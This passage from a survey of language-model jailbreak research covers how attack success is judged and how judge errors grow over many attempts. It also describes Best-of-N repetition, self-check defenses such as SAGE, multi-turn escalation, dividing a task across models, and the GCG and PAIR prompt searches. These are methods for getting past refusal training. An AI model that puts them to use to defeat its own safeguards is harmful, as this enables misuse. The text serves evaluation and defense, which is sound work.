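| Trained classifier | Whether the reply fits a category of harmful output | May react to harmful wording that gives no help |
| Language model with a rubric | How well the reply meets written criteria | Results vary with the model, the criteria and the cutoff |
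| Human | Whether the reply meets written instructions | Slow and costly, and non-experts can't check technical accuracy |

StrongREJECT, a rubric that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was a response to "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model appears to comply but gives nothing useful. The judging model first decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, s and c, each from 1 to 5. The score runs from 0 to 1:

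(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. One attack translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% under refusal matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

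More structured judges seem to agree better with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and StrongREJECT's rubric agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but only 65% of the replies it flagged there were real successes. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, because the same paper introduced both.

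*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 replies from attacks on four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. Judges may do better on ordinary replies, because people labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed the clear refusals that are easy to judge. That selection can't explain the whole gap between these results and Mu's, because Mu's second set also left out refusals. The two studies also used different attacks and labeling rules.

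With repeated attempts, flagged replies matter most because a single one is enough to count a request as a success. According to the paper, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or about 22%.

### How many attempts magnify a judge's errors

Timm and colleagues use an automated judge that counts a reply as a success only if it passes three checks: it must comply with the request, stay relevant to it, and contain enough of the harmful content listed in a rubric for that request. Members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 attempts by hand, and the judge agreed with 89.0% of their labels. It wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures (false positives) and missed 23.6% of the successes (false negatives).

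Those figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy. In the first comparison, the error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. Reviewers then relabeled the 84 replies on which judge and human disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and sided with the judge in 18 cases. They didn't recheck the replies on which the two agreed, so the review could only improve the judge's score.

Even with a false-positive rate of only 2.3%, a judge that errs independently each time has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.977^100) of recording at least one false success in 100 failed attempts. A model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore have a measured ASR@100 of about 90%.

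False negatives lower the measured success rate for single attempts, but they matter less as real successes accumulate, because the judge is unlikely to miss every one. The table applies both error rates to requests that all have the same true chance of success.

| True chance per attempt | Measured ASR, one attempt | True ASR@100 | Measured ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 63% | 95% |
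| 20% | 17% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

In practice, a judge's errors cluster in certain domains. Timm and colleagues found false-positive rates of 7.6% for chemical requests, 2.2% for radiological and nuclear ones, 1.2% for explosives, and zero for biology and cyberattacks. With equal numbers of requests from each domain, these false positives alone would produce an ASR@100 of about 52%, compared with 2% for single attempts. The 52% is only a rough illustration, because the rates are based on eight errors in total.

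FAR.AI's leaderboard is less vulnerable to false positives, because a universal jailbreak must work on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests and scattered errors can't add up to that. However, its judge can miss successes. If it missed 23.6% of them in every domain, a prompt would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The leaderboard therefore probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than they found.

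Other evaluators accept more false alarms to miss fewer hazardous replies. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If these errors were independent, there would be a 99% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of ten safe replies as a success. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference to cancel some of this error, but its report warns that the errors may differ between attacks and systems.

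Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, give direct evidence of the magnification. They ran two judges on the same 310,000 replies, from 100 attempts at each of 100 requests for each of 31 combinations of model, attack and defense. One judge was a language model that decided whether the reply completed the harmful task. The other was WildGuard, a classifier that also reacts to harmful intent. The judges agreed on 87.6% of individual replies.

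For the attack that presents the request as a coding task, the two judges' ASR@100 figures still differed by up to 40 percentage points, and WildGuard's was sometimes lower. The study's largest gap was for the other attack, against a defense that paraphrases prompts. In that case, the judges' success rates for single attempts were 1.9% and 18.2%, a gap of 16 points, and their ASR@100 figures were 41% and 99%, a gap of 58. WildGuard was apparently flagging replies that only restated the request.

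The gap between the two judges can shrink over repeated attempts when an attack usually succeeds. On an undefended Llama model, the success rates under the two judges were 50% and 70% for single attempts, but 95% and 99% for a hundred attempts. Zhang and colleagues used the language-model judge for their main results. It agreed moderately well with one author's labels on 100 replies, but none of those replies came from repeated attempts or from the models in the study.

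One remedy is to judge each reply several times and count a success only if every verdict is "harmful", as Monteuuis, Chen and Petit do in *The Great Pretender* (2026). If errors were independent, two verdicts per reply would cut the 90% in the earlier example to about 5%. But repeated verdicts don't correct a judge that always mistakes a certain kind of reply for a success. Using several different judges doesn't fully solve this, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

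That paper instead recommends collecting several flagged replies per request and correcting for the share that are real successes. On one small model, this correction moved Best-of-N, which resends a request with random changes, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough, because a request with many flagged replies is more likely to have at least one real success than a single flagged reply is to be one.

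### Whether the attempts are really different

Researchers often estimate ASR@N from a stored batch of M replies per request. If k of the M replies succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over all requests gives ASR@N for any N up to M. The arithmetic is correct for any stored batch, but it describes an attacker's chances only if the M replies came from genuinely different attempts.

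Zhang and colleagues discovered that their hundred attempts with one attack were a single attempt repeated, with slight differences caused by numerical noise in the software that ran the model. The attack always turned a given request into the same prompt, and they had set the target model to pick its most likely token every time. Each reply looked normal, so reading the replies couldn't have revealed the fault, which had also affected three earlier rounds of experiments. The researchers turned on random sampling for both of their attacks and reran everything.

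To test for this fault, they count the distinct replies to each request, take the median over all requests and divide it by N. A value near 1 means almost every reply was different, and after the repair the main experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value suggests the fault but doesn't prove it, because a filter that always returns the same refusal also produces identical replies.

A high value doesn't guarantee a useful search either. Two replies count as distinct even if they differ by only one word, and two sets with the same number of distinct prompts can get very different results against the same filter. The test can therefore detect a false search but can't measure how many independent chances the attacker had.

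### Whether the answers are useful

A reply can be correctly judged a success even if it would help nobody. The human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. FAR.AI's labelers required enough specific detail for an expert to check, but didn't check whether the detail was right.

Zhang and colleagues graded the usefulness of replies that their judge had already counted as successes. The lowest grade was for replies that had structure but no real content, the middle one for partly concrete answers, and the highest for specific, usable detail. Of 469 successes against one defended Llama model, 53% got the lowest grade and 12% the highest. When only replies with the highest grade counted, the number of requests with at least one success fell from 67 in 100 to 24. The size of the drop is uncertain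 because the same model served as both judge and grader, but counting all successes clearly overstates the practical danger in this case.

A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse, a loss that Nikolić and colleagues (2025) called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that this loss disappears as models become more capable. If so, results from small open models may understate how useful a jailbroken frontier model would be, and developers can't count on poor answers as a safeguard.

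### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must be valid. An earlier study failed the first condition by comparing a rate of 89% for its own method with 31% for the gradient search GCG. The 89% came from the best of 392 replies per request, while the 31% came from a single reply.

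A fair comparison gives the unmodified request the same number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies from a Llama 2 model to each of 160 unmodified requests, with high randomness, and measured a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model and requests, with a similar but not identical judge. Much of that attack's apparent strength may therefore have come from the number of attempts.

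Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran a similar test on the same Llama 2 model, with 100 replies to each of 50 plain requests. The success rate was 100% under refusal matching, 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria, and about 42% by the researchers' own informal reading. Plain repetition did produce harmful answers, but refusal matching, the weakest judge, counted twice as many successful requests as StrongREJECT.

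Measurements can be invalid even when the same judge scores both sides of a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge makes more false positives on one system and more false negatives on the other, the measured failure rates can be 60% and 46%. Researchers therefore need to check the judge separately for each model and each attack.

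For others to compare its results, a report must state four things:

- **Budget:** how many attempts and replies each request received, when the search stopped, and what other models or computing it used.
- **Judge:** the exact model and instructions, its error rates on replies from the attacks and models tested, and whether the attack used the same judge to guide its search.
- **Threshold:** the score at which a reply counts as a success, how useful the answer must be and, for a universal jailbreak, the share of requests on which it must work.
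- **Distinct attempts:** how many different prompts and replies each request produced.

If researchers publish the verdict on every attempt, others can recalculate the success rate for fewer attempts and correct it if the judge later proves unreliable.

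## Experiments with repeated, combined and divided requests

An attacker can use a program to prepare hundreds of prompt variants in advance, send them all and keep any harmful answer, without learning anything from the replies. Most of the experiments below test attacks of this kind. The others test attacks spread over a conversation, in which the attacker reacts to earlier replies but carries nothing over to the next conversation.

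### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests a very simple attack. A program randomly changes characters in a harmful request and sends the result to the model. It repeats this with new random changes to the original request until a judge flags a reply or the budget runs out. For images, the program changes the look of a picture of the written request, and for audio, the sound of a spoken version.

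The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and made up to 10,000 attempts at each in text and up to 7,200 in images or audio. They read every reply that the automated judge had flagged. A reply counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if the information was incomplete.

| Target model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
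| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When asked once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 0.6% of the plain text requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. Resending the plain request is a fairer baseline than asking once. With 500 text attempts each, the random changes succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests as plain resending for two of the three models, and on 22 times as many for the third. Most of the successes on the GPT and Claude models came within the first 100 attempts, but only 22% to 30% of those on the Gemini models did.

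Prompts that had worked once usually failed when they were reused. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts another 100 times, text prompts got a harmful reply about 30% of the time on average, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than finding patterns that reliably produce harmful replies.

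The wording still matters. A 46% chance of success is far above that of a typical attempt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a hundred attempts succeeded on only 41% of requests. The researchers also repeated the text attack with the models set to always pick the most likely token, which removes nearly all randomness from the replies. The final success rate fell by less than one percentage point on one model and by 28 points on another, so changes to the prompt alone can supply much of the variation the attack needs.

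Some requests were consistently harder than others. When the researchers ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Such variation makes the formula that assumes equal chances of success for every request overestimate ASR@N.

### Later tests of repetition

Random changes kept working on some later models, including GPT-4.1-mini in the tests by Feng and colleagues and small open models in Biroli's.

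Ordinary rewording gives similar results on a smaller scale. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, and sent 25 prepared variants of each. Heverin coded the replies by hand and counted even partial help as an escape from refusal. Escapes made up 4.4% of GPT-4o's replies and 5.3% of GPT-4.1's, but 27.7% of the GPT-4o prompts and 31.8% of the GPT-4.1 prompts led to at least one escape.

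The escapes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If all prompts had been equally likely to escape refusal, 25 variants would have produced at least one escape for about 67% and 74% of prompts on the two models, more than twice the actual shares. The content of the request mattered more than how Heverin varied it. Requests for the text of ransomware notes escaped refusal 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never did.

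Heverin didn't send the original prompts 25 times unchanged for comparison, so some escapes may be due to the models' randomness rather than the new wording.

Fixed techniques do much worse against recent frontier models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed transformations to each of 7,826 harmful requests and counted a reply as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful replies to 80 of the 46,956 prompts (0.17%) and Claude Fable 5 to 17 (0.04%). Even if each success came from a different request, the six attempts per request would have succeeded on about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5.

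Attacks worked better when another model rewrote each request once to be more persuasive, without seeing any replies. They succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.4% to Fable 5 and 7.6% to the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. These experiments also made only one to six attempts per request, far fewer than Best-of-N, so the results don't show how well the same models would resist thousands of random variations.

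### Repetition against a model that checks itself

A defense can block nearly all individual attempts and still fail when an attacker makes a hundred. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Depth, Not Breadth* with two attacks on open models, making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests. One attack was Best-of-N with random changes to the text. The other expressed the request as the same coding task each time and relied on the model's randomness to produce different replies.

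Without a defense, the random changes succeeded at least once on 89% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 92% to Qwen2.5-7B and 62% to Gemma-2-9B. For the coding task, the rates were 95%, 96% and 97%. The coding task worked on about half of single attempts and the random changes on only 4% to 17%, although the two attacks had similar ASR@100 on Llama and Qwen. For requests that succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was under two with the coding task and between 11 and 25 with the random changes.

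The researchers then added SAGE, a published defense that tells the target model to assess a request before answering it in the same reply. SAGE's developers had reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded with SAGE in place.

| Target model | Coding task, 1 attempt | Random changes, 100 attempts | Coding task, 100 attempts | Coding task, 100 attempts, actionable detail |
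|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues stress that combining the coding task with repetition yields a success rate 9 to 68 times the sum of the rates for each alone. This comparison makes the result look more surprising than it is, because any technique with a small chance of success gains a lot from a hundred attempts. If every request had the average chance of success in the first column, a hundred attempts would succeed on about 99% of requests to Llama, 83% to Qwen and 20% to Gemma. The measured rates are lower on all three models, so repeating the coding task is more than enough to explain the increase. The coding format is still essential, because resending the plain request to Llama a hundred times under SAGE succeeded on only 7% of requests.

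The last column is a better guide to practical harm because it includes only specific and usable answers. But its counts are small, and the true figure for Gemma could be zero (95% interval 0 to 3 requests).

The Gemma results are also the clearest example of why single-attempt results mislead. In a later round, with a corrected version of the coding task, SAGE stopped 99.8% of single attempts, and LlamaGuard, a separate classifier that screens prompts, stopped 95.6%. But when each of the 100 requests was tried a hundred times, at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests under SAGE and on 10 under LlamaGuard.

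Out of 10,000 attempts, about 20 succeeded under SAGE, spread over 12 requests, while about 440 succeeded under LlamaGuard, all on just 10 requests. An attacker needs only one success per request, so most of those 440 gave no further advantage.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the scattering to SAGE's design. The target model writes the safety verdict itself, with the same randomness as the rest of its reply, so repeating a prompt creates more chances for a wrong verdict. A separate classifier gives an identical prompt the same verdict every time.

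They tested this explanation by making the target models always choose their most likely token. Under SAGE, the number of requests with a success fell from 59 to 16 on Llama, from 17 to 1 on Qwen and from 12 to 0 on Gemma. Without a defense, it fell proportionally much less, from 96 to 83, 98 to 86 and 97 to 74 respectively. It also fell proportionally less under SelfDefend, a defense that gets a fixed verdict from a separate model, from 21 to 13, 20 to 16 and 21 to 17. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the two defenses differed in the same direction, but by too little to be sure. Removing randomness also changes which answers a model tends to give, so the test doesn't completely isolate the verdict.

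The researchers recommend separating the safety check from the answer. They didn't measure the added delay and cost, or how many harmless requests such a design would refuse.

SAGE also depends on whether the model acts on its own assessment. Qwen and Gemma refused in 97.3% of their replies to the coding task, but Llama explicitly refused in only 33.3%, which fits its much higher losses. A self-check that works on one model may therefore not protect another.

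Another defense, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases each prompt several times and takes a vote. It cut the coding task's success rate on single attempts from about 50% to 33% on Llama and Qwen, but lowered ASR@100 by only two to four percentage points. The defense therefore appears to stop a third of successful attacks when tested on single attempts, but an attacker could recover nearly all of them by trying again.

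### Combined techniques

Combining two techniques in one prompt is much less reliable than repeating one. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a language model apply 12 basic techniques two at a time, in both orders, making 132 pairs. They tried every pair on 520 harmful requests and three models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. A pair passed if both techniques were still recognizable in the finished prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either technique alone.

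Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs passed, or roughly 7 to 18 pairs, depending on the model. No pair consistently improved on its parts across all three models.

Many pairs failed because one technique interfered with the other. If the first technique altered the characters of a request, the second often couldn't be applied to the result, and most of these pairs never produced a prompt with both techniques intact. Reversing the order sometimes worked better. Other pairs were compatible but still rarely succeeded. In one group of pairs, both techniques survived in an average of about 338 of the 520 prompts, but the success rate was 0.76%.

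A fictional scenario, the strongest single technique, usually worked less well when combined with another technique. Alone, it succeeded on 46.6% to 69.9% of requests, while most of the other techniques succeeded on less than 20%. Adding it after a weaker technique raised the weaker one's success rate, but the pair did worse than the fictional scenario alone. An evaluator who compared the pair only with the weaker technique would miss this drop.

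Even 5% to 14% may be too high, because Bugnot and colleagues measured each pair only on the requests for which both techniques had survived, but measured the single techniques on all 520. If the surviving requests were easier than average, this comparison favored the pairs. With 132 comparisons per model, some pairs will also have scored higher by chance.

These results weaken the hypothesis that unusual combinations succeed because they are unlike anything in safety training. An unusual prompt must also remain a request that the model can understand and carry out. But Bugnot and colleagues applied their pairs without adjusting them or searching for better ones. Timm and colleagues searched a much larger set of combinations and found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

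This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who combined a technique with repetition. Repetition gives the same technique more chances to succeed, while adding a second technique changes the prompt and can make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues also combined a technique with repetition, and putting an optimized opening before each request raised Best-of-N's final success rate on GPT-4o from 86% to 97%.

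### Many-shot prompts and gradual escalation

Many-shot prompting, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2024, fills one long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. The attacker hopes the model will continue the pattern. It resembles the proof by Wolf and colleagues, in which each added sentence of bad behavior makes more bad behavior likelier. The attacker sends all the examples in one prompt, so the traffic is that of a single-prompt attack.

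Hughes and colleagues tried a prompt with 100 such examples on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alone, it succeeded on 6.3% of requests, about ten times the rate for plain requests. Combined with Best-of-N, it succeeded on 74% after 274 attempts, while Best-of-N alone had needed about 6,000 attempts to reach that rate.

In gradual escalation, the attacker begins a conversation with harmless questions and moves towards the refused request, so that the model's earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing. The best-known method, Crescendo, also dates from 2024. According to *M2S* (2025), people who attacked models over several turns had succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defenses that held automated single-turn attacks to success rates below 10%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several turns, because the multi-turn attacks were carried out by people and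 the single-turn attacks were automated.

Other studies report large gains from extra turns. In *AutoAdv* (2025), a program adapts its messages to the target's replies, and its success rate rises from 35% with one turn to 86% with five. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations succeed more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, but the single prompts came from a different method, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference.

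A five-turn conversation also gives the attacker up to five chances. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time, slightly more than AutoAdv's 86%. In practice, some requests are harder than others, so independent attempts would succeed less than 88% of the time, and the conversation may still have helped. To measure how much, the single-turn attack would also need five attempts.

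In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, from interchangeable parts and ran them on 159 HarmBench requests with the same limits on turns, retries and restarts. Some attacks lost much of their apparent advantage with these limits, and changing the judge altered the ranking again.

The researchers then swapped the parts one at a time. The part that writes the prompts accounted for most of the differences in success. Repairing failed prompts, and deciding when to retry or start over, helped moderately. An attack built from the best parts of two earlier ones outperformed both on 19 of 21 target models. So the success of a multi-turn attack depends more on what the attacker writes than on the number of turns.

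Longer conversations did little to help the attacker in a small test of newer models. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes five automated conversations with each of three models. The attacks succeeded in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, one with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.2. Three of the four successes came in the first round and the other in the second. The average lengths in the paper imply that the other 11 conversations ran to ten rounds without success. The attacking model refused to write three of the messages meant for Gemini, which made Gemini look somewhat more resistant. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models, but the results don't support the idea that a model's resistance steadily weakens over a conversation.

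*M2S* merges the turns of a conversation into one prompt and presents this as a way to combine the effectiveness of a conversation with the efficiency of a single message. To the extent that this works, the attack's strength comes from its content and does not require the model's intermediate replies.

### Tasks divided among requests and models

An attacker can also avoid asking a model for output it would refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied tasks that have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult part, and a weaker model that refuses less does the easy, harmful part. Strictly speaking, this isn't a jailbreak of the capable model, because it never produces anything it was trained to refuse.

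One experiment measured how often models could produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 300 combinations of programming task and flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded 2.0% of the time. Used together, they succeeded 42.7% of the time.

In the study's control, where a single model did both parts, Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3.3% of the time, and Mixtral, another weak model, did worse than when it attempted the whole task at once. Dividing the task therefore helped only because it allowed different models to be combined.

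Gains were smaller on tasks where a person couldn't easily separate the harmless part. For 130 hacking scripts, a weak model proposed related harmless tasks, a stronger one solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus. In two other experiments, combinations of models did better than single models at making explicit images and at writing messages to manipulate simulated social media users. The manipulation results are the weakest evidence because GPT-4 played the users.

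In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested divided requests on questions that were hard and reliably refused. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions. Weak models usually got these questions wrong, a safety-trained model refused them, and several capable models without strong refusals agreed on the answers. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into pieces that looked harmless, sent them to the target and worked out an answer from the replies. Each attack could make up to 12 calls to the target per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, with the best of three single-turn attacks in the third column.

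| Target model | Asked directly | Best single-turn attack | Gradual escalation | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 65.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 84.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

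Dividing questions into pieces had by far its largest advantage on GPT-5, the model that best resisted the other attacks. GPT-5 answered almost none of the original questions but 48.3% of the pieces. On the two models that already answered most questions when asked directly, division did worse than the other attacks.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained, because refusals count as wrong answers and a model that refuses everything scores below random guessing. The right baseline is the weak model alone, which scored near the level of guessing, or about 25% if each question has four options. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5 roughly doubled the attacker's score. The test also measures knowledge of separate facts, whereas a real project would need many correct answers in a row.

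### When variety helps

Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of varying the prompt from that of re-expressing it. The table shows how many of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at least once in 100 attempts.

| Prompts sent | No defense | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, resent unchanged | 52 | 7 |
| Plain request, random character changes | 89 | 3 |
| Plain request, paraphrased | 69 | not tested |
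| Coding task, resent unchanged | 95 | 67 |
| Coding task, paraphrased | 99 | 74 |

Without a defense, variety helped the plain request a great deal, and random character changes helped more than paraphrases did. Variety could add little to the coding task, which already succeeded on nearly everything. Under SAGE, character changes didn't help the plain request, and the rise from 67 to 74 for the coding task was within the margin of error. Against a separate classifier, variety mattered much more than the coding format. An attacker who doesn't know which defense is in place therefore can't tell which kind of variety will help.

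Variety can come from a model's own randomness as well as from new wording. Biroli found that sampling several replies to each variant can use less computing than sampling one reply to each of many variants, although earlier work had seen no such benefit. In conversations, Zhang, Wei and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could do as well as having a model invent many, if the part writing the prompts was good. The number of different prompts or strategies is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

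Varying a prompt makes it worse when the change removes information the model needs to answer. In many of the pairs of techniques that Bugnot and colleagues tested, one technique damaged the other in this way. Dividing a task can also do this. When Brown and colleagues divided biology questions that the target was willing to answer, the score was lower than when they asked directly, because the weak model had to piece together an answer that the stronger one could have given.

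## Experiments with automated search that uses feedback

An automated prompt search, unlike Best-of-N, uses each result to choose the next attempt. Almost every such search repeatedly proposes a prompt, tests it on a model, scores the outcome and revises the prompt.

The search needs more feedback than whether an attempt worked. If a thousand failed prompts all score zero, the scores give no basis for choosing which ones to build on, and the search is no better than random guessing. Search methods therefore use signs of progress among the failures, such as a small rise in the probability of a compliant answer. The main families of methods differ in where they get these signs and in what they change in response.

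| Family | Feedback it needs | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | Gradients of a loss, which require white-box access | A string of tokens |
| Search by an attacker model (PAIR, TAP) | The target's replies and a judge's score | The prompts, and the attacker's record of what it has tried |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | A judge's scores for many attacks | The attacker's weights |
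| Agents that write search algorithms (Claudini) | The average loss each algorithm reaches | The algorithm itself |

An experiment at OpenAI gives direct evidence that feedback helps. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack another, either through independent attempts or through a sequence in which the attacker could see all its earlier results. The sequence succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and the gap was largest when the attacker had many queries. However, the attacks tried to make the target break its developer's standing instructions, which is a different task from getting past refusal training.

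### Gradient search

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, searches for a suffix to add to a harmful request. It can't use a judge's verdict as its score, because a gradient requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the input. Zou and colleagues instead wrote down an opening in which the model agrees to the request, and had the program look for a suffix that makes this opening likely. If the opening consists of the tokens t_1 to t_T, and x is the request plus the suffix, the token-forcing loss is

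L(x) = −[log p(t_1 | x) + log p(t_2 | x, t_1) + … + log p(t_T | x, t_1, …, t_(T−1))]

The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin with that opening and grows as the opening becomes less likely. The method is based on the assumption that a model that has started to comply will continue.

Zou and colleagues considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would limit the search to one wording when many would work. A single word of agreement would be too loose a target, because a suffix could elicit it by changing the subject. They therefore chose an opening that agrees to the request and restates it.

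Each step of the search changes one token. The program computes the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix, which estimates how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. These estimates are rough because swapping a whole token is a large change, so the program uses them only to make a shortlist. It then picks a random batch of swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. These runs account for most of the computation.

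GCG extends an earlier method, AutoPrompt, by comparing replacements across all positions instead of choosing one position first. This small change greatly improves the search. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on a pure search task, making a model output an exact string. With the same number of runs per step, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings for Vicuna-7B and 57% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

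On harmful requests, where any real attempt to comply counted as a success, GCG succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2 when it searched for a separate suffix for each request. GCG was also used to search for a single suffix that fit 25 requests at once, by adding up their losses. On Llama 2, that suffix worked for 88% of the 25 requests and 84% of 100 others, a higher rate than the suffixes tailored to each request. One possible explanation is that the loss only measures how likely the opening of the answer is. A suffix can make the opening likely without making the rest of the answer follow, and this may happen less often when the suffix has to fit many requests.

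These rates are mainly of historical interest, and even in 2023 they depended heavily on the setup. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested GCG on the same Llama 2 model with different requests and a different judge, and GCG succeeded on 2% of the requests.

### Search by an attacker model

Chao and colleagues designed PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) to search without gradients and produce prompts a person can read. It uses language models as an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker receives the desired output and writes a prompt, along with a short assessment of how it improves on the last one. The target answers that prompt with no memory of earlier attempts. If the judge rules the answer unsuccessful, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and tries again.

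The judge returns only a yes or a no, so the attacker has to look for signs of progress in the text of the answers. Refusals, for example, often include the reason the request was refused.

For PAIR, Chao and colleagues generally preferred to run many short searches in parallel rather than a few long ones, with at most 90 queries per request. Each prompt therefore went through very few revisions, and a good part of PAIR's success may have come from the number of fresh starts, as in Best-of-N.

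In a test on 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama 2, 3% against Claude 1 and none against Claude 2. For most of these models, a successful search took between 10 and 33 queries on average. GCG used about 256,000 evaluations per request, although these ran on the researchers' own copies of the target models.

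The judge was Llama Guard, a classifier. On a sample of 100 replies with human labels, it wrongly counted 7% of the failures as successes and missed 47% of the successes. False successes can accumulate over 90 attempts, but there were none in about 9,000 attempts on Claude 2, so the judge evidently classifies plain refusals correctly. False successes probably come from replies that partly comply, which would inflate Vicuna's 88% success rate much more than Claude 2's zero. Missed successes would lower the measured rates.

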